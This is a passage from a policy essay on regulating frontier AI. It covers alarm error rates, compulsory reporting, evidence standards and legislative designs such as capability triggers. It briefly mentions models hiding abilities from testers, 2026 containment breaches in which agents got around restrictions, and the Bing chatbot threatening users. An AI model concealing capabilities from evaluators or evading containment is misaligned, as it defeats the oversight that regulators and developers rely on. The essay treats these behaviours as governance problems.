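- Of the 980 other signals, 98 set off an alarm.
- Of the 114 alarms, 16 are right, or about 14%.

In general,

share of alarms that are right = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of signals that are real, s is the share of real ones the panel catches, and f is the share of the others that set off an alarm. Catching every real danger would raise the result only to 17%. Cutting f from 10% to 1% would raise it to 62%. A panel that wants officials to trust its alarms should therefore work hardest on weeding out false ones.

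A regulator that had to restrict a model after every alarm would be wrong six times out of seven. A duty to examine each alarm is much easier to defend. If the examination had the same error rates as the first screening, and its errors were independent of the screening's, it would confirm about 13 real dangers and 10 false alarms, so about 57% of the confirmed alarms would be correct.

The second look would raise the number of missed dangers from 4 to about 7 of the 20 real ones. Regulators should therefore keep closed cases on file and reopen them when new evidence arrives. The errors of the two stages also might not be independent, since a model that hides an ability from the first testers may well hide it from the second.

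The right response also depends on cost. If p is the chance that an alarm is right, B the harm that a response would prevent if it is, and C the cost of responding, then responding is worthwhile on average when

p × B > C

At a probability of 14%, the harm prevented has to be at least seven times the cost. Testing a model for two weeks would often meet that threshold, but keeping it off the market for a year might not, unless the possible harm was very large. If a second examination raises the probability to 57%, the harm only has to be about 1.8 times the cost. Some emergencies leave no time for a second examination, which is a reason to give regulators temporary powers, with a quick review afterwards.

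Nobody knows the real values of b, s and f for AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton researchers quoted by Casper and colleagues, say that estimating the probability of risk from artificial general intelligence is not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate it. This lack of data weakens any claim that alarms about unprecedented dangers will usually be right, or usually wrong. A body that had to record every alarm and its outcome could estimate its false-alarm rate within a few years, at least for common risks such as cyberattacks. Its missed dangers would be harder to count, because most would be discovered only after causing harm.

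### Obliging companies to supply information

The main argument for a duty to supply information is that developers know far more than governments about their own models. *The Closing Window* (2026) says governments need to know when to restrain AI, ideally before anyone builds a system that could cause a catastrophe directly or automate AI research. It therefore calls for mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of computing hardware, and for whistleblower protection. Otherwise a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

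Whittlestone and Clark asked for much less in 2021. They wanted governments to study only what any customer could see. Companies would have found this easier to accept, but customers cannot see the most capable models when companies keep them for internal use. The voluntary reports that the America First Policy Institute prefers would cover some of those models, if companies chose to mention them.

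Casper and colleagues defend compulsory reporting by distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they work. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that uncertainty can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

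They list 15 measures of this kind, including a register of frontier models, internal and outside risk assessments, and reports on incidents and compute use. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine in full and five in part. The UK and the US each had only one in full, a government AI institute. California and New York have since added reporting duties.

Opponents say such measures burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this work, and that a badly drawn threshold would give some firms only a little extra paperwork. Their reply seems right for registering a model but less convincing for an independent risk assessment, which could take a small firm a lot of time and money, so a revenue test would be worthwhile.

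A harder objection is that information duties lead to heavier regulation. Sacks's charge of "regulatory capture" against Amodei's plan partly reflects this fear. Casper and colleagues concede that regulation does gradually expand, but argue that elected officials would add new rules only because the evidence had persuaded them. They think it would be risky to keep a democracy from learning about what it consumes.

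This reply holds only if officials weigh the evidence fairly. A body set up to look for risks has an incentive to keep finding them, and it may give little attention to the drawbacks of restrictions. One remedy, suggested by the America First Policy Institute's proposal, is to have the same body also look for rules that have become unnecessary. Legislators could also limit how regulators use the information, as the two House texts would.

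### How much evidence policy should wait for

The dispute over evidence became prominent in 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models, and called for risk management based on science. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California had written that there was little scientific evidence of such models causing mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems.

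*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, takes a narrower position. It calls for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policy. It also calls for a registry, evaluations, incident reporting and monitoring, though according to Casper and colleagues it gives regulators no particular role in these.

Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is biased towards inaction. Companies disclose selectively. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Researchers study what is easy to measure. A good safety record can also mislead, as it did before the space shuttle Challenger broke up on its tenth launch. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent years asking for more proof while the harm continued.

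The paper also reports that five of *A Path*'s 17 authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies, including Meta. *A Path* later gained a note that some affiliations were unlisted, but the note did not identify them. Readers were entitled to know about these ties, but neither the ties nor the tobacco industry's misuse of a similar argument shows that the argument is wrong about AI.

The two sides are closer on monitoring than their exchange suggests. Requiring a company to report its test results commits a government to very little, so such a requirement should pass Bommasani and colleagues' test. Casado's standard is harder to meet. Outsiders can measure the marginal risk of released models without new laws, but to measure it for unreleased models, they need data that companies hold. If governments cannot require that data until they understand the risk, they may have to wait for companies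 to volunteer it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) broadened the definition of evidence beyond observed harms to include modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical experience. This is sensible for new technologies, but the argument then becomes how far legislators should trust a simulation. *Regulating AI* describes a more demanding alternative, the precautionary principle, under which those who promote a technology must first show that its benefits justify its spread. Applied strictly, this principle would go well beyond monitoring and probably delay useful products too.

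Part of the 2024 debate is out of date because the containment breaches of 2026 gave legislators observed cases of agents getting around restrictions. The breaches were not mass-casualty events.

DeepMind's paper proposes deferring some risks until more evidence is available, because safeguards are easier to design once developers know how a capability will arise. It assumes that capabilities do not usually jump when the inputs to AI development grow steadily, though the overall pace may increase. Deferral is safe only if someone watches for the evidence and has time to act on it, so the proposal also supports the case for monitoring.

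### Designs between a voluntary system and a strict duty

Legislators have several options between leaving monitoring to goodwill and forcing a regulator to act.

| Design | What the law would require | Nearest example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports at intervals | The body publishes on fixed dates | The UN panel's yearly reports | Reports may become routine |
| Act or explain | The regulator acts on advice or gives reasons for not doing so | The European Systemic Risk Board | The reasons may be thin |
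| Sunset clause | The mandate ends unless legislators renew it | H.R. 9363, after five years | Experienced staff may leave as the date approaches |
| Capability trigger | New duties begin when models reach a measured level | Compute thresholds, which use a proxy | The result depends on the test |

An act-or-explain rule suits a system with many false alarms. The AI Office could close the six in seven alarms that were false in the invented example, but it would have to examine each one closely enough to justify its decision. It could explain itself privately to a parliamentary committee when publication would help attackers. The rule would also show whether the panel's alerts were any good, since a series of well-reasoned refusals would suggest that the panel was raising too many.

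Capability triggers let people who disagree about the future agree on a plan. Someone who expects no dangerous model for 20 years loses little by accepting duties that begin only when one is close. The trigger has to be below the dangerous level, however, because the response takes time. If H is the time horizon at which a model becomes dangerous, r the number of months needed to respond and D the doubling time in months, the trigger should be at

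H × 2^(−r/D)

Suppose a government needs six months to respond before a capability reaches a dangerous level. The trigger would be at 59% of that level under AISI's earlier doubling time of eight months, and at 41% under the later estimate of 4.7 months. A government that had written 59% into law would have only about three and a half months to respond at the faster pace.

The choice of test matters even more. AISI's estimate of the frontier time horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 when it let models process more text, so whether models reached an 8-hour trigger would have depended on the testing budget. *The Closing Window* acknowledges that existing tests often miss important abilities and that work on how AI could cause a catastrophe is at an early stage. Legislators could name the ability that concerns them and require an expert body to choose the test and review it every few months.

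Sunset clauses reassure people who fear that a temporary mandate will grow into permanent regulation. They also force legislators to review the law. At the recent pace, the time horizon would double almost 13 times in five years, so few of the original definitions would still make sense. But if the whole body expires, it loses the protection from political turnover that the America First Policy Institute wants a statute to provide. Legislators could instead set an expiry date only for the thresholds and definitions.
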